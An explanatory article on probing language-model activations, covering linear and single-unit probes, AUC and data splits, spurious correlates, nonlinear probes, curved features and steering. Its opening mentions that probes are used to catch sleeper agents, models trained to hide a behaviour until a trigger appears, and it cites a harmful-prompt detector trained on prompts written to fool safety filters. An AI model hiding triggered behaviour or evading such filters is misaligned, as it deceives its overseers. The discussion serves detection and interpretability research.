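# Testing for a concept along one direction of a network's activations, with linear probes and with generative priors

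## What it means to test for a concept with one number

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how a neural network turns an input into an output. A standard problem is to find out whether the network's internal state carries some recognisable property of the input, such as that a passage is about baseball or that a statement is false. The internal state is a list of several thousand numbers, and nobody can see such a property by looking at it. So researchers reduce the list to a single number and check how well that number separates inputs that have the property from inputs that lack it. They call this probing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) cites its use in detecting safety-relevant quantities, removing knowledge from models, and catching "sleeper agents", which are models trained to hide a behaviour until a trigger appears.

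### Activations and where they come from

The network under study (the host model) is usually a transformer language model. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector per token, called an activation. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model, this vector has 4,096 coordinates. A token's activation can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so only the last token's activation can depend on the whole text. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) explains that experimenters therefore often keep only the last token's activation as a summary of the text.

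A layer does not compute its activation from scratch. It adds something to the activation it receives. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step as

new h = h + Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h)).

Here h is the incoming activation, Attn is the attention module, which moves information between tokens, and MLP is a multi-layer perceptron, which processes each token separately. The running total is called the residual stream. It carries all the information that later layers receive from earlier ones, so it is a natural place to look for concepts.

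Inside the MLP, a matrix turns the activation into a much longer vector, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate, and a second matrix brings the result back to the original size. Each coordinate of the longer vector is an MLP neuron. Because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, the choice of axes matters to the computation. The residual stream has no such favoured axes, because one could rotate its coordinates and adjust the neighbouring matrices without changing what the model computes. A neuron is therefore a better candidate for carrying one concept than a coordinate of the residual stream. Even so, Barez and colleagues report that single neurons often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

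A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network meant to undo that mixing. It rebuilds an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes a vector z = σ(W·h + b), where σ is a nonlinear function; z is much longer than h, and nearly all its entries are zero. Its decoder adds up the dictionary directions, weighted by z. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of z, and uses no concept labels. Each entry of z is called an SAE feature, and researchers hope each feature will stand for one concept.

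### A concept, defined by examples

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, and they allow for concepts that humans have no word for. A test needs a narrower definition, given by two sets of examples. A test for baseball could use passages about baseball as positive examples and passages about other sports as negative ones. The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones, because if they were recipes instead, a number that tracked sport in general would pass the test.

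The best-known baseball test is one of 113 yes-or-no tasks assembled by Kantamneni and colleagues, whose sports tasks use athletes' names as inputs instead of passages. The basketball task, for example, labels "Jimmy Butler" 1 and "Steve Balboni" 0. A number that does well on these tasks tracks which sport a named person plays, which is close to "text about baseball" but not the same thing.

A test built from labelled examples can also pick up whatever happens to correlate with the concept. One of the 113 tasks asks whether a human or ChatGPT wrote a text. An SAE feature did fairly well on it, but responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The machine-written samples more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how well a probe can do by relying on such correlates, using an image classifier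 and 148 kinds of object. For each object they trained an ordinary probe, collected object-free images that the probe wrongly accepted, and trained a second probe with only those images as its "positives". Although the second probe was never trained on a picture of the object, it identified the object with 74% accuracy on average, against 81% for the ordinary probe and 50% for guessing. A good result therefore shows that the number tracks something that separates the two sets of examples, but that something may not be the concept.

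### Score, threshold and AUC

A score is any rule that turns an activation into one number, with higher values meant to indicate the concept. The following example uses six invented sentences with invented scores.

| Sentence | Baseball? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The reliever walked in the winning run. | yes | 2.1 |
| He hit forty home runs that season. | yes | 1.4 |
| The Reds traded him in July. | yes | 0.3 |
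| The bowler took three wickets before tea. | no | 0.9 |
| She won the second set on a tie-break. | no | 0.2 |
| The goalkeeper saved a late penalty. | no | −0.5 |

A threshold turns the score into a yes-or-no answer. With a threshold of 1.0, the test detects two of the three baseball sentences and has no false positives. With a threshold of 0.25, it detects all three but also accepts the cricket sentence. Both thresholds classify five of the six sentences correctly, so the choice between them depends on which mistake is worse.

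AUC, short for "area under the curve", avoids the choice of a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn positive example scores above a randomly drawn negative one, with a tie counting as half. Three positives and three negatives make nine pairs. The positives at 2.1 and 1.4 score above all three negatives, and the positive at 0.3 scores above the negatives at 0.2 and −0.5 but below the one at 0.9. The positive scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling them all, or applying any other transformation that keeps their order, doesn't change it.

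Six sentences are far too few. If a score has nothing to do with baseball, it ranks them at random. The three positives can occupy the six ranks in 20 equally likely ways, and in one of these they take the top three places, so a useless score has a 1 in 20 chance of a perfect AUC. Among the 4,096 coordinates of a Llama activation, about 200 would get a perfect AUC by luck alone. The same problem arises whenever someone searches for a good score instead of testing one fixed in advance.

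Larger samples reduce the problem, and splitting the data keeps the rest of it out of the reported result. Experimenters fit the score on a training set, make any remaining choices on a validation set, and use the test set only once, to compute the result they publish. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for single units that track each of the 113 concepts. For each concept, they shortlisted units using the training data, picked the one with the best validation AUC, and reported its AUC on the test data.

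Choosing a threshold on the test data can inflate a method's scores. Hazenoot and colleagues tested for environmental, social and governance content in company texts, using 1,000 labelled sentences per topic for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing. For one of their methods, they chose the threshold on the validation sentences, then repeated the exercise with the threshold chosen on the test sentences. Accuracy rose by 0.013 on average and by 0.038 at most. F1, a measure that combines missed positives and false alarms, rose by as much as 0.252. These increases came from choosing only a threshold, and choosing among thousands of units leaves much more room for luck.

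### Three things "present" can mean

If a test for baseball comes out well, saying that the concept is present in the host model could mean any of three things.

- Can someone who has the whole activation work out whether the text is about baseball? This is decodability.
- Does one number that was already there, such as a neuron or an SAE feature, do the separating by itself? This is concentration.
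- Does the host model's output depend on the information? This is use.

A toy example shows that a concept can be perfectly decodable from a model's activations without being concentrated in one coordinate or used by the model. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. Let c be 1 for baseball and 0 for other sports, and let n be a whole number from 0 to 9, all equally likely, that has nothing to do with sport. The host model stores n + c in the first coordinate and n in the second, and its output depends only on the second. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives c, so baseball is perfectly decodable. But the first coordinate alone has an AUC of only about 0.6, because n varies much more than c, and the second has an AUC of exactly 0.5, so neither concentrates the concept. The host model doesn't use the concept either. Replacing the first coordinate with a copy of the second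 removes all information about baseball but leaves the output unchanged.

Each gap also appears in real networks, in a milder form. In the basketball task, Kantamneni and colleagues got an AUC of 0.995 from a probe on the whole activation of Google's Gemma-2-9B, and 0.943 from the best single SAE feature they found. That feature captures most, but not all, of what the whole activation offers for the task.

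A probe can decode information that a network has no need for. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes a network trained on a synthetic task in which one property of the input was pure noise, yet a probe could still decode that property well above chance. To test whether a network uses a property, one has to change the activation and watch the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with an image model that counts shapes. They copied the activation of one shape from a picture with two shapes into the model's run on a picture with one. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, although a probe could recover the count from those activations only poorly. In the final layers, a probe recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activation had no effect on the answer. The model was small and the pictures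 were artificial, but the mismatch ran in both directions, so decodability is neither sufficient for use nor a reliable measure of it.

All three questions come up in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), which examines Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images. A probe on the whole activation was about as accurate as possible at every layer. A probe on a single number, the activation's position along one vision–language axis, was informative only from layer 0 to layer 15. Intervening along that axis had its largest effect at layer 5. The one-number probe was perfectly accurate at that layer, but it also did well throughout the early layers, so its results alone could not have singled out layer 5.

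### Directions and units

In the toy model, c is one number, the first coordinate minus the second. This does not count as concentration because neither coordinate holds c on its own, and computing it requires knowing which coordinate to subtract from which. So c is read along a direction that combines two coordinates, whereas a unit is a single coordinate.

A direction is a fixed vector v in activation space. Projecting an activation h onto it means multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the products, which gives the number v · h. In the toy model, v is (1, −1). There are infinitely many directions, and we can choose one based on the labels.

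A unit is one coordinate of a representation chosen in advance, such as the residual stream, the MLP neurons, or the features of an SAE. There are many candidate units, but finitely many, and the labels are used only to choose among them. Some units are also directions. A coordinate of the residual stream is the projection onto its own axis, and the simplest kind of MLP neuron adds a constant to a projection and sets negative results to zero.

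Other units correspond to no direction. Take four activations, with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) as positives and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) as negatives. A unit that multiplies the two coordinates gives 1 for both positives and −1 for both negatives, so its AUC is 1. No direction v can do better than chance, because it gives the positives scores a and −a and the negatives b and −b, and the wins always total two out of four pairs. The units that Luo and colleagues study contain a product of this general kind, and most of them come after several other nonlinear steps. Unlike a direction, such a unit supplies no vector that one could add to an activation to make the host model produce more text about baseball.

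### Two routes to the number

One way to get a score is to train a linear probe, which learns a direction v from labelled passages. We run the passages through the host model, collect the activations h, and fit v so that v · h is high for baseball and low for other sports. The labels determine all of the probe's several thousand weights, and the probe works to the extent that a flat boundary can separate the two groups of activations.

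The other way is to learn how activations are distributed first, without labels, and then look for a unit that tracks the concept. Luo and colleagues trained a generative model, which learns to produce new samples resembling its training data, on a billion activations from a Llama model. They then used labelled tasks to search the generative model's internal units for one that tracked each concept. For baseball they found a unit with an AUC of 0.99. In ordinary web text, the three passages that activated this unit most strongly were about a player from Curaçao in the Major Leagues, a winning run in the ninth inning, and the baseball commissioner's views on steroids.

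## What a linear probe assumes

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of an activation by a fixed weight and adds up the products. Raising one coordinate by a given amount therefore changes the score by the same amount, whatever the values of the others. This is a strong restriction, because activations come out of dozens of nonlinear steps. The restriction does no harm under one simple model of activations, and most of the problems a probe can have arise when real activations depart from that model.

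### Where the weighted sum comes from

Suppose the activations of baseball passages form a Gaussian cloud, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, centred at μ₁, and the activations of passages about other sports form a second Gaussian cloud centred at μ₀. Suppose both clouds also have the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. The clouds then have the same size, shape and tilt, and differ only in position.

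The best score for an activation h is its log-odds: the logarithm of the probability that h came from a baseball passage divided by the probability that it did not. If π₁ and π₀ are the shares of the two kinds of passage, Bayes' rule gives

log-odds = log(π₁/π₀) − ½(h − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₁) + ½(h − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₀).

The two long terms are squared distances from h to the two centres, in units that allow for the spread of the clouds. When we multiply them out, each contains hᵀΣ⁻¹h, once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so the squared terms cancel. What remains is

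log-odds = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹h + constant.

This is the projection of h onto the direction v = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. In this model, no other score, linear or not, can have a higher AUC. The AUC depends only on D, the distance between the two means along v, measured in standard deviations. It is 0.76 for D = 1, 0.92 for D = 2 and 0.98 for D = 3.

Linear discriminant analysis estimates the two means and Σ from labelled examples and puts them into the formula. Most experimenters instead use logistic regression, which assumes that the log-odds have the form v · h + b and finds the v and b that make the observed labels most probable. This assumption is weaker than the Gaussian model. For example, if the coordinates are binary and independent within each class, each coordinate that is on adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, so the log-odds are linear even though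 the coordinates are not Gaussian. A good AUC requires even less, since the log-odds only have to increase with v · h.

### The difference of means

A simpler method leaves out Σ and uses μ₁ − μ₀, the direction from one mean to the other. It gives the best direction if, for instance, all coordinates vary equally and independently. If they don't, it can do badly. In the earlier toy network, which stores n + c and n, c marks baseball and n is unrelated to it. The means differ only in the first coordinate, so the difference of means is (1, 0). A probe along that direction uses only n + c, where the variation in n obscures c.

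Correcting for Σ fixes this. Within each class, the two coordinates rise and fall together. If we add a little independent noise to each so that Σ has an inverse, then Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) points almost exactly along (1, −1), and the AUC is close to 1. The second coordinate gets a large weight even though it contains no information about baseball, because subtracting it from the first removes the noise they share.

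In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared the plain and corrected difference of means with logistic regression. They used simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", and Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They prove that if the two classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance Σ, logistic regression with unlimited data finds the same direction as the corrected difference of means. They apply the correction only when the test statements are of the same kind as the training statements, because other kinds may have a different Σ. On new kinds of statement, the plain difference of means did worse than logistic regression in the smallest model and about as well in the other two.

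Σ is also hard to estimate, which is a practical reason to leave it out. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and experimenters often have a thousand labelled examples or fewer. With fewer examples than coordinates, the estimated Σ has no inverse unless the experimenter regularises it. Having too few examples also causes a problem for logistic regression. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a probe for each of 148 objects, using 50 pictures with the object and 50 without, and every probe classified all its training pictures correctly. When that happens, infinitely many directions fit the training data perfectly, and which one the experimenter gets depends on the fitting algorithm.

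### A concept that changes the spread

The Gaussian model assumes that the classes differ only in their means. Suppose instead that a coordinate x follows N(0, 9) in baseball passages and N(0, 1) in passages about other sports, so that its mean is zero in both classes but its standard deviation is three times as large for baseball. The squared terms in the log-odds no longer cancel. With equal numbers of each kind of passage, the log-odds are (4/9)x² − log 3, so a value far from zero in either direction is evidence of baseball. A linear score can only rank passages by x or by −x, and both rankings have an AUC of exactly 0.5 because both distributions are symmetric about zero. Ranking by |x| gives an AUC of (2/π) arctan 3, or about 0.80.

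A theorem that Marks and Tegmark take from earlier work on erasing concepts makes the point general. If the two classes have the same mean, then no weighted sum of coordinates achieves a lower loss than a constant, for logistic regression or any other method with a convex loss. The converse also holds for logistic regression: as soon as the means differ, some weighted sum beats a constant. So a shift in the mean is exactly what logistic regression needs in order to learn anything. (The theorem concerns the loss, not the AUC. If two classes have equal means but one is skewed, some direction may rank them better than chance, but logistic regression has no incentive to find it.)

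How much this matters depends on where one probes. An MLP neuron that sets negative values to zero turns x into max(0, x), whose mean is 0.40 when x follows N(0, 1) and 1.20 when x follows N(0, 9), so the difference in spread becomes a difference in means. If a second neuron computes max(0, −x), the two add up to |x|. A linear probe on the MLP neurons could then reach an AUC of 0.80, and so could a probe on a later layer if the MLP writes the result into the residual stream.

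A linear probe is unlikely to fail completely on real data, because two sets of passages will nearly always differ a little in mean along some of several thousand coordinates. A more realistic risk is that the probe relies on a weak shift in the mean and misses a much clearer difference in spread.

### A concept that needs two features at once

The same pair of neurons also solves the earlier four-point example, where no direction beats chance. In that example, the concept is present when the two coordinates have the same sign, which is a version of the logical operation XOR ("exclusive or"). If one neuron receives h₁ + h₂ and the other receives its negative, together they can compute |h₁ + h₂|, which is 2 for both points where the concept is present and 0 for the other two.

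Truth and negation can produce this layout in a real network. Whether "The city of Denver is not in Vietnam" is true depends on both whether the city and the country belong together and whether the sentence contains "not". In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements about cities separated along one axis, and that their negated versions separated along the same axis in the opposite direction. They attribute this to the layers representing something like "close association" between the city and the country, which goes with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. A probe trained there on plain statements would label true negated statements as false and false ones as true. A probe trained on an equal mix of both kinds could not use that axis to separate true statements from false ones.

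The two axes became perpendicular in later layers and lined up in still later ones. By then the network itself had done the nonlinear step that a linear probe cannot do. Model size had a similar effect. True and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model, but in a common direction in the 70-billion one. Whether truth has its own direction therefore depends on the layer and the model.

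### What nonlinear probes gain

If many concepts took one of these two forms, a probe that could multiply coordinates would far outperform a linear one. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues built such a probe in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) to detect harmful requests. They add products of two to five coordinates to the usual weighted sum. Giving every product its own weight would require far too many weights, so they build the term of degree k from 64 learned directions u, as a weighted sum of the powers (u · h)ᵏ. The squared term alone handles both counterexamples, because x² detects a difference in spread and (h₁ + h₂)² solves XOR.

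They trained on about 87,000 prompts labelled harmful or harmless, many of them written to fool safety filters, and tested on 1,700 more. They averaged each prompt's activations over its tokens. The table gives F1 scores on the test prompts, as percentages. The bilinear probe uses only pairwise products, and the MLP probe is a small neural network with about as many weights as the polynomial probe.

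| Host model | Linear | Bilinear | MLP | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial beats the linear probe on all four models, by between 0.04 and 1.35 points. For Gemma, it uses about 1.4 million weights, compared with 5,377 for the linear probe. For Llama, whose figures come from layer 16, moving the linear probe back four layers improved its score more than making it nonlinear did. In a separate sweep over layers, the linear probe scored 84.62 at layer 12, and the polynomial 84.78. Changing the set of prompts had a much larger effect than either change. On held-out prompts from the training collection, the linear probe for Gemma scored 97.83, almost ten points above its test result.

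Some gains were larger than the averages. On Gemma, the polynomial was almost ten percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on requests for private information about individuals, and on prompts involving stereotypes and discrimination. The same probes were also tested, without retraining, on a collection of chat messages of which 7% were toxic. The linear probe had an F1 score of 46.3 and the polynomial 57.7. The choice of threshold doesn't explain this difference, although F1 is sensitive to it when so few messages are toxic. The polynomial caught more of the toxic messages (82% against 79%) and wrongly flagged fewer of the harmless ones (8.0% against 12.5%), whereas changing the linear probe's threshold could improve one of these figures only by worsening the other.

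Comparisons from 2026 mostly found small differences between linear and nonlinear probes, and the results depended heavily on the amount of training data. The clearest case is *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026), a study of whether activations carry information about misconceptions. It reports that on a dataset of 565 examples, a two-layer MLP probe did worse than a linear one in 11 of 12 combinations of model and condition. On a dataset of 15,384 examples, the MLP probe did better in all 12, by 0.007 to 0.032 in F1. A small dataset can therefore make a concept look more linear than it is, because the larger probe overfits.

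MLP probes also do little better than linear probes on medical questions. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested for the truth of medical statements written in four styles, from textbook prose to casual speech. The average AUC was 0.741 for linear probes and 0.763 for MLPs, and only one of the 16 pairings of model and style showed a gain large enough for the confidence intervals not to overlap. In *MedProb* (2026), which probes models that answer questions about medical images, switching from a linear probe to an MLP raised accuracy from 81.4% to 81.6% on one model and lowered it from 81.3% to 80.9% on another.

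A nonlinear probe may be more accurate than a linear one because it solves the task itself, combining information that the network has never put together. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) gives this as a reason for using linear probes. In that study, nonlinear probes raised accuracy but did not change the conclusions about which models and layers carried the information.

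*When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) appears to show this problem. It tests whether CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, represents spatial relations. In the early layers, an MLP probe recovered more spatial information than a linear one, scoring 0.214 on the paper's index. The same MLP scored 0.218 on a plain list of the words in each caption, so the early-layer gain, which disappeared by layer 10, may come from the probe combining words. Logistic regression scored 0.359 on the word lists, well above the MLP, so a more flexible probe isn't always a stronger one.

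To allow for this, one can measure each probe's accuracy on randomly assigned labels and subtract it from the probe's accuracy on the real ones. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) defines a "linear separability gap" as the MLP probe's corrected accuracy minus the linear probe's. A negative gap suggests that the MLP's extra capacity was used for memorising.

A nonlinear model can also help to choose a direction. Hazenoot and colleagues compared linear probes with a method that trains a nonlinear predictor on the activations, then extracts the five directions to which its output is most sensitive. The linear probes were more accurate for all three topics on all four models. On social content with Llama-3.1-8B, they scored 0.921, against 0.852 for the better of two versions of the other method. Both methods end in a projection, so this result compares ways of finding directions and doesn't show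 that the concepts themselves are linear.

For the concepts tested so far, one direction usually captures most of what a larger supervised probe can extract from the same activations. The exceptions tend to be particular categories or unfamiliar data, so an average score on familiar data does not show them.

### Circles and other curved shapes

Some concepts have more than two values, and those values may have their own arrangement. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for such arrangements. They grouped dictionary directions that point in similar ways, then rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In the rebuilt activations from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each lay around a circle in calendar order.

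A feature with two coordinates may just be two separate features, such as latitude and longitude. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. The weekday circle came closer to this definition than typical groups did. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also indicated that the models use the circles for calendar arithmetic.

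Whether a linear test works on a circle depends on the concept. If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle, projecting onto the line from the centre through Monday gives Monday the highest score, so the AUC is 1. The weekend also works, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours and a straight line can separate them from the other days. "Monday or Thursday" doesn't work, and no direction in the plane of the circle gives it an AUC above 0.6. Identifying the day takes two numbers, because most directions give the same or nearly the same score to days on opposite sides of the circle. Engels and colleagues point out that their circles are still linear in one sense, since each lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace. A probe on the whole activation may also avoid these limits, because the activation contains more than the circle.

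The curve between the days is less clearly meaningful. Engels and colleagues reported that a time of day shifts the representation towards a neighbouring day, as if late Monday lay partway to Tuesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on three models and concluded that the weekdays behave like seven separate states that happen to form a circle. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}" for 22 clock times. The time moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

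Interventions by Gupta and colleagues support the same conclusion. When they pushed an early activation around the circle at a steady speed, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly between days. Pushing the activation towards the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train, but an equal push away from the circle, along the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction by one to two hours. Clock time varied mostly along a direction nearly perpendicular to the plane of the circle.

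This supports using linear probes, at least for weekdays, because seven tight clusters suit a yes-or-no test and clock time seems to have its own axis. The question is still open for other curved shapes that researchers have reported, such as helices for numbers, some of which may well be continuous.

Work on steering, which means changing activations to change a model's output, offers less direct evidence. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to move an activation towards a described concept in several small steps, each of which depends on the activation's current position. The learned paths were curved and differed from token to token. On a benchmark that rates from 0 to 2 how well outputs combine the concept with fluency and following the prompt, the method scored 1.025 with Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.178 for adding a fixed difference of means.

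Curvature can explain only part of that gap. The method of Jin and colleagues scored 0.837 on concepts it had not seen in training when it took a single step, which cannot bend, and 1.015 when it took three. Most of the advantage over a fixed vector must therefore come from other things, such as fitting the step to each activation or training on the text that the model goes on to produce. A concept reached by a curved route can also still have a flat boundary around it, and a probe only has to identify which side of the boundary an activation is on.

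### A correlate in place of the concept

Even when every geometric assumption holds, the formula for the best direction uses every difference between the classes, whether or not it is part of the concept. Suppose one coordinate tracks horses and another tracks grass, and within each class they vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Pictures with horses average 1 unit higher on the first coordinate and, because horses mostly stand in fields, 2 units higher on the second. The best linear score gives grass twice the weight of horses and has an AUC of 0.94. On pictures where grass is equally common with and without horses, its AUC falls to 0.62. If horses now appear mostly on beaches and the grass shift reverses, it falls to 0.17. A probe on the horse coordinate alone would score 0.76 in all three cases, but choosing probes by their accuracy on the original pictures would rule it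 out.

The image probes of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues behaved rather like this. The probes they trained without any pictures of the object were nearly as accurate as the ordinary ones and pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). The probes for sinks and toilets had a similarity of only 0.44, even though sinks and toilets often appear in the same rooms. A probe for cars responded to road and vegetation, and several probes for buildings relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky tends to appear there.

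They also replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with random images that did not contain the object. Accuracy fell from 0.829 to 0.551, barely above guessing. The plain difference of means did no better, falling from 0.804 to 0.535. Extra training pictures did not improve it, because if 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, the one that doesn't barely changes the mean. Logistic regression did improve with more data.

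Some of the drop may occur because pasted pictures are unlike the photographs the image network was trained on, making the object harder for the network to recognise. No method scored above 0.61 on these pictures, including one that was trained on outlines of the object and so was unlikely to rely on the background. But that method lost only 4 percentage points when the backgrounds changed, compared with 28 for the ordinary probe, so reliance on the background accounts for much of the ordinary probe's drop.

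In text, vocabulary plays the role of the background. On the company texts of Hazenoot and colleagues, a classifier using only counts of words and word pairs identified content about corporate governance with 85.6% accuracy. Linear probes on the activations of models with up to 31 billion parameters scored about 86%, which a probe could reach by tracking governance words alone. On environmental content, the probes scored about 95% and the word-count classifier 88.3%, so there the activations provided information that word counts did not.

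The remedy is to include examples in which the concept appears without its likely correlates, or the correlates without the concept. A probe for truth might instead respond to how probable a text is, and Marks and Tegmark checked for this with negated statements. The correlation between truth and the probability the 70-billion-parameter model assigned to a statement was 0.95 for simple translations, such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", but −0.89 for the same statements with "not" added. Probes trained to recognise probable text did worse than chance on some of the sets where truth and probability diverged, while probes trained on truth often generalised to those sets. Training on statements together with their negations helped further.

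This rules out one correlate. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't separate truth from common belief using only simple, uncontroversial statements. Refining the probe wouldn't help, because separating the two would take statements that are true but widely doubted, or false but widely accepted.

### The direction that separates and the direction that acts

A probe's direction may not be where the model keeps the concept, though people often treat it that way and add it to activations to see what the model does. The toy network writes baseball into its activation by adding (1, 0), but the direction that separates best is (1, −1), where the second coordinate only cancels noise. Adding half of (1, −1) to the activation of a passage about cricket raises the probe's score by exactly the amount that separates baseball from other sports. It also changes the second coordinate, the only one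 that affects the network's output. An experimenter who sees the output change could easily conclude that the network uses information about baseball, which it never does.

Marks and Tegmark found a large difference of this kind in a real model. They trained probes on statements about cities, then added each probe's direction to the activations while the model labeled Spanish translations true or false, to make it label false ones true. A score of 0 meant no change, and a score of 1 meant the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it did true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from logistic regression scored 0.13 and the difference of means scored 0.77, although the two classified the translations about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they scored 0.55 and 0.58 on this task, and 0.99 and 0.89 on the opposite task of making the model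 label true statements false.

Part of the gap in the smaller model may come from the size of the push. Marks and Tegmark scaled each push to raise that probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. When the two directions differ, the logistic regression push is shorter than the difference-of-means push. The ratio of the shorter length to the longer is the cosine of the angle between the directions.

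Marks and Tegmark also found that a direction can affect a model's output even if it separates true statements from false ones poorly. The difference of means between probable and improbable text is a poor test for truth overall, yet in the 13-billion-parameter model it scored 0.70 at making the model treat false translations as true. This may be because probability and truth are closely correlated in those translations, but Marks and Tegmark list the result among the questions they could not answer.

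In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) investigated which parts of a model produce a probe's score and whether the same parts produce the model's next token. They replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that reproduces an MLP's output from a few active features. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to the probe's score and to the predicted token, then switched off the features that contributed to only one. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, removing the probe-only features cut the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the predicted token. Removing the output-only features changed the token every time and left the average score at 101.8.

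The separation was less clean for truthfulness. Removing the probe-only features lowered the truthfulness score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the token in a quarter of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing them had almost no effect on the score.

In these experiments, much of what raised the toxicity probe's score made no difference to the next token, but this doesn't show that models never use what probes detect. Palit and colleagues chose the output-only features because they contributed to the predicted token, so removing them was likely to change it. They also looked at only one token per prompt. A report that quotes an insult may continue with the word "removed" whether or not the model represents the insult as toxic, and that information could still affect a later sentence.

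## Testing one unit at a time

A linear probe can combine every coordinate of an activation, so a good score doesn't show whether a single unit represents the concept. A 1-D probe is a stricter test that measures how well the value of one unit, such as an MLP neuron or an SAE feature, separates positive from negative examples. It uses the labels only to pick an existing unit and to decide whether high or low values indicate the concept, whereas a linear probe uses them to set thousands of weights.

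### What logistic regression adds

Experimenters usually fit a logistic regression to the unit they are testing. With a single value x, the log-odds are wx + b, so the probability of the concept is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(wx + b)).

The regression affects the AUC only through the sign of w. If w is positive, p rises with x, so the examples keep their order and the AUC stays the same. If w is negative, the order reverses and an AUC of A becomes 1 − A.

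The weight w is positive if the unit's average is higher over the positive training examples than over the negative ones, and negative if it is lower. The usual (L2) penalty on large weights shrinks w without changing its sign. Luo and colleagues tuned the strength of this penalty by cross-validation, which can't have affected any unit's AUC. The regression does affect measures based on yes-or-no answers, such as F1, because w and b set the threshold x = −b/w at which p passes one half.

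The regression in a 1-D probe can only keep or reverse the order of a unit's activations, so it misses a unit that takes extreme values in both directions when the concept is present. The earlier coordinate that varied more for baseball is an example.

### The same concept on different axes

Suppose an activation has 16 coordinates. Within each class they vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the concept raises the mean of every coordinate by 1. For Gaussian classes, the AUC is Φ(D/√2), where D is again the distance between the means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Any single coordinate has D = 1 and an AUC of 0.76. The concept raises the sum of all 16 by 16, but the sum's standard deviation is 4 because the independent variations partly cancel, so D = 4 and the AUC is about 0.998. A linear probe with enough data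 would find this sum, while a 1-D probe gets 0.76 with any coordinate.

We can describe the same activations with rotated axes, the first of which points along (1, 1, …, 1). The first new coordinate is the sum of the 16 old coordinates divided by 4. It has a shift of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, so its AUC is 0.998. The other 15 coordinates have no shift, so their AUC is 0.5. A linear probe does equally well on either set of axes, but the 1-D probe's result goes from mediocre to nearly perfect, because it depends on the coordinate system as well as on the information in the activations.

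In any set of perpendicular axes, the squares of the 16 shifts add up to 16. This total is split equally among the coordinates in the original axes, and it all falls on one coordinate in the rotated axes. Random axes fall in between. In more than half of all random rotations, at least one coordinate has a shift above 2, and therefore an AUC above 0.92. Because a fairly good unit can appear on random axes, it is useful to compare a network's own units with random mixtures of them.

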